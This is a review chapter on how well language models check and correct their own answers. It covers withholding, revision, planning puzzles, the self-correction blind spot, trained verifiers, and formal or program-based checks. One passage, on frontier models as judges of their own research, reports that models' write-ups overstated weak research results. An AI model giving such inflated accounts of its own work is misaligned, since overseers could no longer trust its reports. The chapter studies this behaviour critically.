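The limits in the second row are the precision values that Lu and colleagues use to calculate verifier gain. A real solver falls short of these limits because it never finds the right answer to some questions.

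For revision, let $A$ be the solver's accuracy, $F$ the false acceptance rate and $R$ the false rejection rate. If a revision repairs a share $u$ of the rejected wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of the rejected right ones, the new accuracy is:

$$A_{\text{new}}=A+(1-A)(1-F)\,u-A\,R\,s$$

When a solver is right 95% of the time, revision can fix few errors but could turn many right answers into wrong ones. The checker that helps the weaker solver therefore makes the stronger one worse. Withholding an answer is safer than revising it, because a false rejection then loses a right answer but does not replace it with a wrong one.

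### Withholding doubtful answers

A model already assigns a probability to every answer it gives, so a separate check is worth running only if it does better than that probability. Phalod tested this in 2026 with five small open models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

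The models did not write their answers. A program computed how likely each option was as a continuation of the question, in two ways. If an option has $L$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$ and $q$ is the question, the scores are:

$$s_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(t_j\mid q,t_{<j}),\qquad s_{\text{avg}}=\frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{L}$$

The summed score favours short options because every extra token lowers the total. Averaging removes this penalty but can overcorrect. For example, if one option is a single token with a probability of 0.2 and another has three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the short option has the higher sum (−1.61 against −1.82) but the long one has the higher average (−0.61 against −1.61). Softmax turns the options' scores into probabilities, and the highest is the model's confidence in its answer.

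To compare such scores with P(True), Phalod used a *risk-coverage curve*. The program sorts the answers from most to least confident and keeps only those at the top. *Coverage* is the share of questions it still answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A useful score gives a low risk at low coverage, whereas a random one gives about the same risk at every level of coverage. Only the order of the scores matters, so a constant bias towards "true" doesn't change the curve. The table shows points on the curves for Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the best results for P(True).

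| Questions and score | AUROC | Wrong at 80% coverage | Wrong at 50% coverage | Highest coverage with at most 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, averaged likelihood | 0.555 | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge, P(True) | 0.886 | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, summed likelihood | 0.753 | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA, averaged likelihood | 0.593 | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
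| TruthfulQA, P(True) | 0.667 | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA, summed likelihood | 0.742 | 37.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, a user who tolerated 10% wrong answers could have accepted answers to 46% of the questions using P(True), compared with about 1% using the averaged likelihood. But the averaged likelihood was easy to beat because it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The summed likelihood, which needs no second pass, came close to P(True) on ARC-Challenge and was clearly better on TruthfulQA.

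Part of the summed score's advantage comes from better answers. P(True) judged the options with the best averaged score, while the summed score both chose the answers and determined which to withhold. On ARC-Challenge, the options with the best average were wrong 39.8% of the time. At 80% coverage, 23.5% of the answers kept by the summed score were wrong. Even if every withheld answer had also been wrong, the summed score's overall error would have been only 38.8% (0.8 × 23.5% + 20%), so it must have started with more right answers. Phalod applied P(True) only to the answers chosen by the averaged score, so the results don't show whether P(True) would improve on the summed score's answers.

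For some models, the check was harmful. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama's AUROC fell from 0.562 with the averaged likelihood to 0.363 with P(True), so withholding answers with low P(True) scores would remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The prompt's wording also affected the results. Presenting the check as an audit raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA from 0.548 with the default wording to 0.620. On ARC-Challenge, the AUROCs for the two wordings never differed by more than 0.026.

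One explanation for the contrast is that many wrong options in TruthfulQA are common misconceptions. A model that has learned one will choose it and then confirm it. Phalod suggests something similar but warns that the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

The results may not apply to current frontier models. TinyLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B each got about 28% of ARC-Challenge right, barely better than guessing among four options, so they lacked the knowledge to check answers. The DeepSeek model was also trained to reason at length, which P(True) doesn't allow. P(True) sometimes improved AUROC while worsening the Brier score, so a user still needs some answers marked right or wrong to choose a cut-off.

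### Asking the model to revise its answer

Revision was popular in 2023, after several papers reported large gains from having a model criticise its answer and try again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that many of those gains depended on the answer key, which a user would not have. In the earlier experiments, the program checked each answer against the key and stopped asking for revisions as soon as the model was right.

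Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with the review in its context. The questions included grade-school math problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | First answer | Revision with the key | One revision without it | Two revisions without it |
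|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

When the verdict comes from the answer key, the false rejection rate is zero, so revision never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The formula above then has no negative term, so accuracy cannot fall. On multiple-choice questions, the key reveals more, because a model told that its choice is wrong can pick another option.

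Without the key, GPT-3.5-Turbo kept its first answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K questions. When it did change an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. GPT-4's fall on GSM8K fits the table at the start of this section, since a solver that is right 95.5% of the time has little to gain from revision. (It answered only 200 of the questions, so the fall from 95.5% to 89.0% amounts to 13 answers.)

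The collapse on CommonsenseQA probably has another cause. The wrong options there are plausible, and asking the model to find problems with its answer may push it towards a different one whether or not the first was right. In that case the prompt moved the threshold. Gentler wording reduced accuracy less in some tests. After one revision on GSM8K, Llama-2-70B fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain. No wording raised accuracy above that of the first answer.

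Huang and colleagues also found unfair comparisons in earlier work. In one method, three copies of a model criticise one another's answers. After two rounds and nine responses, it solved 83.0% of GSM8K, but a majority vote over nine separate answers solved 88.2%. Another reported gain, on a writing task with required words, came from a revision prompt that explained the task more fully than the original prompt. When the researchers put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any revision, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

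*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) states the opposite conclusion in its title. The ProCo method, described in the section on working backwards, is a more specific counterexample because it raised the accuracy of models from the same period without an answer key. Asking a model to recover a hidden condition is a more precise test than asking it to look for mistakes in general.

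### Puzzles and plans

Models may have seen the answers to school problems in training, which casts doubt on such results. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used puzzles that a program can generate and check exactly. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver colours each point so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, the solver plans how to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with obscured names.

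GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate prompt, and tried again if it rejected the solution, for up to 15 rounds. The prompt for each new attempt included all earlier attempts and criticisms. For comparison, in another version GPT-4 answered the original question up to 15 times, without criticism, until an exact checking program accepted an answer. The table shows how many of 100 problems each version solved, GPT-4's error rates as a checker, and the $d'$ calculated from those rates.

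| Task | One attempt | GPT-4's own verdicts | 15 attempts, exact checker | False rejection | False acceptance | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 28 | 21% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 40 | 96% | 7% | −0.2 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 68 | 15% | 19% | 1.9 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 9 | 97% | 0.5% | 0.7 |

GPT-4 was 72% accurate as a checker on both graph colouring and Blocksworld. On graph colouring, however, it reached that figure by rejecting nearly every solution, and its verdicts did not separate right solutions from wrong ones. The loop therefore discarded most of the right solutions and ended on later, worse ones. On Blocksworld, the verdicts did separate good plans from bad ones, and the loop solved 15 more problems.

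Graph colouring is easy to check in principle, because one only has to look at each connection in turn. But when GPT-4 criticised answers, it mentioned connections that did not exist and misreported the colours. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated 24 correctly and still marked the answer as wrong.

The Game of 24 result is harder to explain. The loop solved two fewer puzzles than a single attempt, which could be chance, but a checker with a $d'$ of 2.1 should have produced a gain. Stechly and colleagues measured the checker's error rates in a separate test of 4,100 proposed solutions, and the wrong answers GPT-4 produced in the loop may have been harder for it to reject than those in the test.

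They also conclude that detailed criticism helps little more than telling the solver its answer is wrong. The results on three of their tasks support this, but in Blocksworld the solver succeeded 60 times when the exact checker reported only that a plan was wrong and 87 times when it identified the first error.

A later reply, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), attributes the earlier failures mainly to models' poor ability to evaluate their own work. It proposes a similar loop for planning, again with the model as the only critic, and presents it as effective. The Blocksworld result makes this plausible, because GPT-4 could already improve its plans in the one planning task where its verdicts were reasonably good.

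### Five rounds with a lenient checker

The loops in these puzzles failed mainly because the checker rejected right answers. A lenient checker instead accepts wrong ones. In the medical audit from the previous section, *Verification Mirage* tested six small models by feeding their own verdicts back to them for five rounds. In each round, the model judged its current answer in a fresh context, then received the verdict and explanation, looked at the image again and gave a new answer.

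Depending on the image dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. If those corrections added 0.9 to 3.5 points, the loop must also have made roughly 8% to 15% of the initially correct answers wrong.

The prompt may have contributed to that damage, because it stated the verdict and then asked for "a corrected answer" whichever verdict it gave. A model whose right answer had been approved therefore still had a reason to change it. Stricter checkers may also have caused more harm. In a test on two of the collections, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 17.2 points, while HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B changed by 0.3. Qwen3-VL-8B was the stricter of the two, having accepted 56% of its own wrong answers over all five collections, compared with 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B.

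MirageCheck, the repair proposed in the same audit, cut the share of initially wrong answers that received at least one false approval from 87.7% to 42.7%. This prevented the loss of accuracy but brought no gain, as final accuracy was 41.3%, almost exactly where it had started. Rejecting a wrong answer only helps if the model can then find the right one, and these models had rarely done so when they solved such questions again.

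### Errors in the model's own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it cannot recognise it, or because nothing prompts it to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by inserting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. For example, a model may correct a user who says that 1 + 1 is 3, but leave the same error uncorrected in its own reply.

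Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot*. If $P_{\text{own}}$ is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error in its own text, and $P_{\text{user}}$ is the share when the user makes the same error, then:

$$\text{Blind spot}=1-\frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of users' errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models not trained for long reasoning. The tests ranged from trivial questions to competition mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

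Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own text. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% it achieved with reasoning on. Models trained for reasoning had little or no blind spot.

Their training data may explain why. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "However" in the sample answers that developers use to train assistants. The typical answer contained none in five ordinary collections, but 30 in one collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 answers written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, even though very few of the answers were mathematical.

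Tsui also studied the internal activations of two small models. The average difference between the activations in the two conditions gives a direction that encodes whether the error is in the user's text or the model's own. When Tsui shifted the activations along this direction, towards the state for a user's error, the models corrected more of their own errors. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work some other way.

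Much of the failure to correct inserted errors is therefore unused ability, since one word is enough to make the same model fix them. For natural errors, there is less evidence of unused ability. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is the minimum share they were able to recognise, because a model may also miss an error in a user's message that it could have found with more effort. But the models may have been unable to recognise the rest, about nine in ten.

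Every case in the test of "Wait" contained an error, so the test did not measure how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer. Doubt alone cannot explain the gain, since the model still had to find the right answer, but some of the gain may come from the model declaring errors more readily. Adding "Wait" after right answers too would test this.

The blind spot also differs from the own-error effect. A checking prompt normally puts the candidate answer in the user's message, where models did well. The medical checkers received answers this way and still accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors. Moving an answer into a new prompt can therefore remove the blind spot, but not a mistake that the solver and the checker share.

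Training on inserted errors may not teach a model to correct its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to notice and fix errors that a program had planted in multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles. The models then continued solutions that contained either planted errors or natural ones, which the same base model had made after ordinary training. In Sudoku, the Qwen2.5 model flagged 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, where it did best, it flagged 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, and in many of the failures it repeated the original mistake. The planted errors covered at least 95% of the natural errors sampled in multiplication, so the models had probably met most of these mistakes in training,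 but they had not learned to recognise them where they naturally occur.

### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to explain the blind spot by how a disturbance grows as the model writes. A small change in the model's internal state at one token affects the state at the next. Multiplying these effects over $T$ tokens gives a matrix $F_T$, whose *spectral radius* $\rho$ is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If $\rho$ is below 1, repeated application of the matrix makes a disturbance die out. The paper states that a blind spot exists exactly when $\rho\ge 1$, and that a word such as "Wait" overcomes it when its relative effect on the internal state, $\kappa$, satisfies:

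$$\kappa>\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The two statements are inconsistent. Where the blind spot is supposed to exist, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word would satisfy the inequality. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is "vacuous" in that range. They compare the condition with the effect of "Wait" at $\rho=0.95$, where their theory predicts no blind spot. The derivation also first gives the opposite inequality, with $\kappa$ below the threshold, and then reverses it without a sound reason.

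The theory also doesn't match Tsui's experiment. It treats a user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state. In the experiment, a program inserted both errors as fixed text, and they differed only in who was marked as having written them. The paper reports that its predictions agree closely with measured blind spots, but that agreement does not support the explanation, given these faults in the argument. Tsui's explanation, based on training data, has better evidence.

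### Frontier models as judges of their own research

The strongest current models check their work without being asked to, and they can work for days on one task. Their final report includes an implicit verdict on whether the work succeeded. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

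The models' write-ups overstated these results. The article's subtitle answers its own question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The overstatement resembles a false acceptance, and it occurred in models far stronger than those in the medical audit. But it is not a clean measurement of false acceptance, because a write-up is also an attempt to present the work well. A model might describe a weak result too favourably and still mark it as a failure if asked for a plain verdict. A false acceptance rate would also require the models to judge successful projects, and the test produced none.

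*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises a related study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days to work on the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. One recurring fault was poor judgement of what makes research good enough to publish. The researchers call their findings tentative, and two projects are too few to estimate a rate.

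In research of this kind, neither substitution nor an exact program can determine whether a result is good enough. Solving and checking both require the same judgement about what counts as success, so a model that lacks it can complete every experiment correctly and still accept a result that experts would reject.

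## Checks that bring in new evidence

A model that checks its own answer often repeats its first mistake because it is relying on the same question and the same training. To catch such a mistake, a check needs something the first attempt lacked, such as a narrower question, correct labels during training, a different notation or a program that does its own calculation. Each of these removes some shared errors but leaves others.

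### A finer reading of the same judgement

A developer can get more from a model's grades without adding any evidence. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by using the probability the model gives each grade, not just the most likely grade. Suppose a model grades two solutions from 1 to 5. For the first, it gives grade 5 a probability of 0.6 and grade 4 a probability of 0.4. For the second, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The most likely grade is 5 for both solutions, so they tie, but their average grades, weighted by probability, are 4.6 and 4.9, which ranks the second higher.

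The full score of a solution also averages over $C$ criteria and $K$ repeated runs:

$$\text{Score}=\frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k}\big[\phi_1\,p_{ck}(1)+\dots+\phi_G\,p_{ck}(G)\big]$$

Here $G$ is the number of possible grades, $p_{ck}(g)$ is the probability the model assigns to grade $g$ on run $k$ for criterion $c$, and $\phi_g$ is that grade's numerical value. No training is necessary.

In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a successful and a failed attempt to speed up a database query. With ordinary grades from 1 to 5, the two tied in 88 of 100 runs, and the successful one won the other 12. With probability-based averages over 20 grades, the successful one won 77 times and lost 23. Breaking the ties at random would have given it about 56 wins, so the probabilities contained useful information that was missing from the written grades.

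Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that a finer scale gives the model no new information about the solution. If the model misreads the task, it will still misread it when grading on a 20-point scale. Repeating the grading reduces random variation but leaves any bias unchanged.

Their coding tests also used a different model to do the checking. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash raised this to 86.5% by choosing among five attempts. Perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%.

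### A narrower question

*Verification Mirage* proposes a fix called MirageCheck, which keeps the same model but changes the judgement it makes. MirageCheck rechecks only the answers that an ordinary check has accepted.

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the candidate answer, which gives a *rival* answer.
2. It compares the two answers without seeing the image, and writes a neutral question about a visible detail that would tell them apart. If one answer places a lesion on the left and the other on the right, the question might be which side it is on.
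3. In a fresh context, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. It then reads the record next to the two answers, which appear in random order, and picks the one that the record supports. A program keeps the acceptance only if the model picks the candidate.

Chain-of-Verification also hid the draft, but here the rival answer determines what to look for and doesn't count as a vote against the candidate. Hiding the answers matters because a model that sees a proposed answer may accept almost anything. When Phi-4-Multimodal judged pairs of conflicting answers to the same question, it accepted both answers in 187 of 255 pairs, and in 63 of 68 pairs where one answer was "yes" and the other "no".

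On average, MirageCheck accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the strongest rival method that forms its evidence before seeing the candidate. This stated figure matches the results listed by model, but the results listed by dataset give a larger drop, from 58.9% to 39.5%. A method that can only withdraw acceptances will always lower this rate, so the share of right answers it rejects matters as much. The table gives both rates for PMC-VQA, one of the five collections of medical questions, with $d'$ calculated from them.

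| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 72.5% | 14.8% | 0.45 |
| Withdraw some acceptances at random | 66.3% | 23.1% | 0.32 |
| Withdraw if a new attempt disagrees | 64.9% | 18.7% | 0.51 |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 0.73 |

MirageCheck rejected about one in five of the right answers that the ordinary check had accepted, and more than two in five of the wrong ones. It was much stricter than the ordinary check and somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a solver that is right 40% of the time, these rates would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 44% to 53%.

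MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, so it should also beat nine ordinary checks. In a smaller test on two collections, a majority of nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of wrong answers and rejected 11% of right ones, while MirageCheck accepted 56% and rejected 25%. Both pairs of rates give a $d'$ of about 0.5, so most of the difference in that test came from a stricter threshold. However, fewer than half of the cases had a usable verdict from every method compared. On MedXpert-QA, the hardest collection for the checkers, MirageCheck cut false acceptance from 76% to 42% but left balanced accuracy at about 52%, barely above guessing.

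The errors that remain shared come from the model failing to see the detail that separates the two answers, and a neutral question will not help with those. Even a correct observation may not be enough. In another experiment, five models judged which half of an image contained a marked region. Without help, 55% of their usable verdicts were right. When the researchers supplied the exact coordinate that settled the question, the share rose only to 60%.

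### Correct labels during training

Training can improve a checker where prompting does not. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models to judge their own answers to mathematics problems. In each round, the model answers a set of problems, and a program labels the answers right or wrong using an answer key. The model then judges some of these answers and gets a reward when its verdict matches the label, but none for solving a problem.

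The training method compares several verdicts on the same answer. If verdict $j$ earns a reward $r_j$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the verdict's *advantage* is:

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose two of eight verdicts match the label and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The matching verdicts have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes the reasoning behind the matching verdicts more likely and that behind the others less likely. Half of the answers in each batch are wrong, so a model that always says "correct" earns only half the possible rewards.

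The answer key provides the outside information, and the model needs it only during training. If the model answers 8 in the problem about Tom's marbles because it misreads "fewer", it may well judge the 8 correct. Rewarding its verdicts for agreeing with each other would strengthen the misreading, but comparing the 8 with the key shows that it is wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested the trained checkers on solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were right.

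| Checker | Before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The gain is large for the smallest model, but for the largest one, training to solve problems helped almost as much. Accuracy also doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better threshold. A test that used the verdicts to help choose among candidate answers is more informative. When the smallest model's own verdicts supplemented a majority vote, they raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on one set of problems and from 25.8% to 27.2% on another, but made no difference on a third. Before training, the verdicts had changed the vote's accuracy by +0.2, −0.1 and −3.6 points on the same sets. The training therefore seems to have slightly improved the model's ability to tell correct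 answers from incorrect ones.

Averaged over six tests, models trained only to check solved about as many problems as models trained only to solve. The smallest model solved 21.7% after training to check and 20.2% after training to solve, while the largest solved 38.4% and 38.9%. The models trained to check wrote shorter solutions, at 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458 for the largest model. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the smallest and largest models their best averages, 22.7% and 40.3%.

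Chen and colleagues discard from the training every problem that the model answered wrongly on all its attempts, because they expect such problems to be too hard to teach it much. This leaves out an important group of errors, since a model may fail on these problems because of a fixed misreading or false belief. The checker learns mostly from errors that the model makes only some of the time. The study covers only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

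### Writing the answer in two languages

Another way to separate two attempts is to have the model express the same content in different forms. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to *formal specifications*, which define in logic the outputs a program may give for each input. A solver program can test code against a specification, but someone first has to translate the user's request into logic.

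Language models tend to repeat their mistakes when they translate a task into a specification. One task asks for the largest position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. In 30 attempts, Qwen3.6-Flash wrote a correct specification five times. Eight times it wrote one that also allows −1 when such a position exists. Choosing the most common meaning by vote therefore selects the wrong specification, and some faulty code would satisfy it.

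The method works as follows.

1. The model writes ten specifications in a standard notation.
2. A program cuts them into fragments, which become the vocabulary of two new languages. It chooses the cuts so that both languages can express all ten specifications, but with differently shaped formulas.
3. The model translates the request again, ten times in each language.
4. A solver looks for a specification in one language that has exactly the same meaning as one in the other. The system accepts only specifications with such a match.

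To see whether this reduced shared errors, Dai and colleagues counted how often two wrong specifications had the same wrong meaning. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, the rate was 25.2% when both used the standard notation and 21.9% when they used different notations. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder tasks, it fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Changing the notation made shared errors less common, especially on the harder tasks, but many remained.

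A specification counted as correct if it allowed every right output in the tests and ruled out every buggy program. Averaged over three model settings, 60% of the specifications the method accepted on HumanEval+ were correct, compared with 52% for the vote. On LiveCodeBench, 57% were correct, compared with 43% for the vote. But the method accepted a specification for only 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, while the vote accepted one for 73% and 49%, so some of the improvement may come from stricter acceptance. The design of the languages also mattered. Correctness fell by 15% in relative terms when the researchers built each language from a separate half of the specifications and dropped the rule about shapes.

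Both languages come from the same ten specifications, and the model reads the same request each time. If the request misleads the model, the second language doesn't supply the intended meaning. A disagreement between the languages can at least reveal that the request is unclear. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but does not mention empty words. In one language, eight of ten specifications required the answer "false" for an empty word, while in the other all ten required "true", and only the user can settle which answer is intended.

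### A program that checks the arithmetic

In the methods so far, a language model still makes the most important judgement. A calculator or algebra program works differently and doesn't share the model's slips. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) run such a program while the model writes its solution. The program picks out each finished equation, substitutes sample numbers for the variables, and compares the two sides. If they differ, it deletes anything written after the faulty line and adds a short message, beginning with "Wait", to point out the error and give the two values. The model continues from there and has to find the correction itself.

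The researchers tested this on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The solutions were only 6–7% longer. Each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and didn't use a second language model.

Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on the solutions in which the program found an error and stayed about the same on the others. Some of the benefit may come from the word "Wait", which was enough by itself to make models correct inserted errors in Tsui's experiments. But the program also shows the model where to look, and it interrupts only when a calculation fails the check.

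Elimelech and colleagues state that the main limit is that the program checks each equation without looking at the question. In the problem about Melanie's pennies, the additions that followed the misreading were correct, so the program would not flag them. It also misses errors in ordinary sentences and in equations it cannot evaluate. Misreadings and poor strategies therefore remain, and the model gets no warning of them.

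### Logic and software tests as tie-breakers

An outside check can also settle close votes among language models. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes a system that does this for syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Models often call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. Five combinations of model and prompt vote on each argument. If the vote is 3–2, a language model translates the argument into logic and a solver called Z3 determines whether it is valid.

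Z3 tests entailment by assuming the conclusion is false and looking for a contradiction. The system first confirms that the premises can be true together, because any conclusion follows from premises that contradict each other.

Of 960 arguments, 76 had a 3–2 vote. The Z3 solver's result replaced the majority answer on 30 of them, correctly on 19 and wrongly on 11. Overall accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%.

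All 11 mistakes came from the translation. One premise was "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass. The model translated the double negative as "no humans are made of glass", and Z3 correctly found that the conclusion did not follow from that. These errors bias the verdict towards "invalid", since a mistranslation usually makes a valid argument invalid but rarely makes an invalid one valid. When Z3 judged every argument, it was right on 97.6% of the invalid ones but only 52.2% of the valid ones.

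*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) used software tests in a similar way. Seven language models voted on whether a program was correct, and the result of a small set of tests replaced one of the majority's votes. Replacing one vote can change the outcome only when the vote is 4–3, so the tests are needed only in those cases. They ran for 16.2% of the programs and raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%.

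But the tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, so using them only as a tie-breaker wasted much of their value. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 occurred when at least five of the seven models agreed, so a tie-breaker could not have corrected them. Shu also found that replacing a randomly chosen vote with the test result improved accuracy without measurably changing the effective number of votes. Measures of independence averaged over all cases can therefore miss a benefit concentrated in a few of them.

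The tests were a subset of the full tests that defined a correct program, so correct programs always passed, but so did programs whose bugs the subset did not cover.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker removes the need to trust the reasoning. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which people or models can write mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program at its core, the *kernel*, checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks, so there is no own-error effect.

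If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions that the proof uses. This assumes that the kernel has no relevant bug and that the author has not added doubtful axioms or left a gap with `sorry`, a keyword that stands in for a missing proof and that Lean warns the user about. A rejection is weaker evidence, because the statement can still be true whether the proof contains a real mistake or only leaves out a step.

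Acceptance does not show that the formal statement means what its author intended. The problem about Tom's marbles makes a simple example. Tom has 12 marbles, 4 fewer than Ann, so Ann has 16. Lean accepts both of these proofs:

```
example (ann : Nat) (h : ann = 12 - 4) : ann = 8  := by omega
example (ann : Nat) (h : 12 = ann - 4) : ann = 16 := by omega
```

Each line declares `ann` as a whole number, gives a premise `h`, states a conclusion, and calls `omega`, a built-in procedure that constructs proofs about whole numbers. The first line contains the misreading of "fewer" in its premise, and its conclusion follows from that premise. The second line states the problem correctly. If the same model writes both the statement and the proof, Lean will catch the model's faulty steps but not its misreading of the question.

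A formal statement can go wrong in less visible ways too. If its premises contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, so Akinfaderin and Diallo tested for contradictions first. Familiar symbols can also have unfamiliar definitions, so a statement that looks right on paper may mean something else in Lean. For the whole numbers in the example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 because the type `Nat` has no negative numbers.

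Dai and colleagues' results suggest that translation is a serious problem for everyday requests. Even when two separately written specifications had exactly the same meaning, about four in ten of those the system accepted failed the tests. The risk is probably smaller for a well-known theorem, because mathematicians have already settled its wording and Lean's library may already contain the definitions.

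A proof checker can also supply the correct labels needed for training. Elimelech and colleagues cite DeepSeek-Prover and AlphaProof as systems that use formal verification both to train a model and to guide its proofs. The checker serves the same purpose as Chen and colleagues' answer key, but it can check a new proof without a reference solution. Someone still has to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the original question. That is usually far less work than checking the proof, which can be much longer.
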